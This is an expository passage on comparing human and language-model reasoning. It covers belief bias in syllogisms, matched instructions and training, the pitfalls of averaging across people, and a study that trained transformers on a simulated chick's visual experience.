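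| | Believable | Unbelievable |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion follows | 89% | 56% |
| Conclusion does not follow | 71% | 10% |

On average, people accepted valid conclusions 32 percentage points more often than invalid ones, and believable conclusions 47 points more often than unbelievable ones. Belief therefore had more influence than logic, even though people had been asked only about logic.

The main evidence that language models share this weakness comes from Ishita Dasgupta, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues, who first reported in 2022 that large language models reason more accurately when the content agrees with what people believe. The problems that were hard for people were mostly hard for the models too, so this sort of error does not distinguish networks from people. The models may have picked up the tendency from human writing, or it may be useful to any learner that has to judge real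 arguments, since an unbelievable conclusion often signals a false premise.

### What a fair comparison needs

The most basic requirement for a fair comparison is to give people and models equivalent instructions and practice. In 2022, Lampinen re-examined earlier research which had found that people handled deeply nested sentences better than language models did. The people had received instructions and a good deal of training, but the models had received no instructions or practice. When he gave large models a short prompt with a few examples, they did better than the people. His reanalysis also suggested that people might have been only guessing on the hardest sentences at first.

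Averages can also mislead. Bazigaran and Sohn averaged the answers of at least nine people to each question and compared them with ten runs of the same model. Suppose that, after seeing 16, three people settle on powers of two, three on squares and three on numbers close to 16. The average would look like one person weighing the three rules equally, even though each person used only one. Ten runs of one model will usually agree with each other more than nine people do. Some of the apparent flexibility of human reasoning may therefore come from differences between people.

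Griffiths and colleagues want to compare people and machines on tasks that are unlike the models' training data and give neither a large advantage. They would compare accuracy and other measures, including the kinds of mistake each makes, how certain each is and whether each can explain its answers.

Matching the learners' past experience is much harder. Nobody can do it fully for people, but it is possible with animals. In 2023, Lalit Pandey and colleagues raised newly hatched chicks in chambers where they saw only one object. They then simulated the chambers in a video game engine and trained transformers on what a chick would have seen there. The networks learned to recognise the object from new angles, as the chicks had. Networks in other experiments may therefore need huge training sets partly because of the tasks researchers train them on, though recognising one object is a small part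 of what even a chick can do.

How closely a comparison should match the experience of networks and people depends on its purpose. A psychologist who wants to know whether a network learns as a child does should give it the kind of data a child gets. A hospital choosing between a network and a radiologist to read its X-rays needs to know how often each will be wrong on the hospital's patients, including patients unlike those either trained on. For that choice, it doesn't matter that the network needed a million scans to learn.
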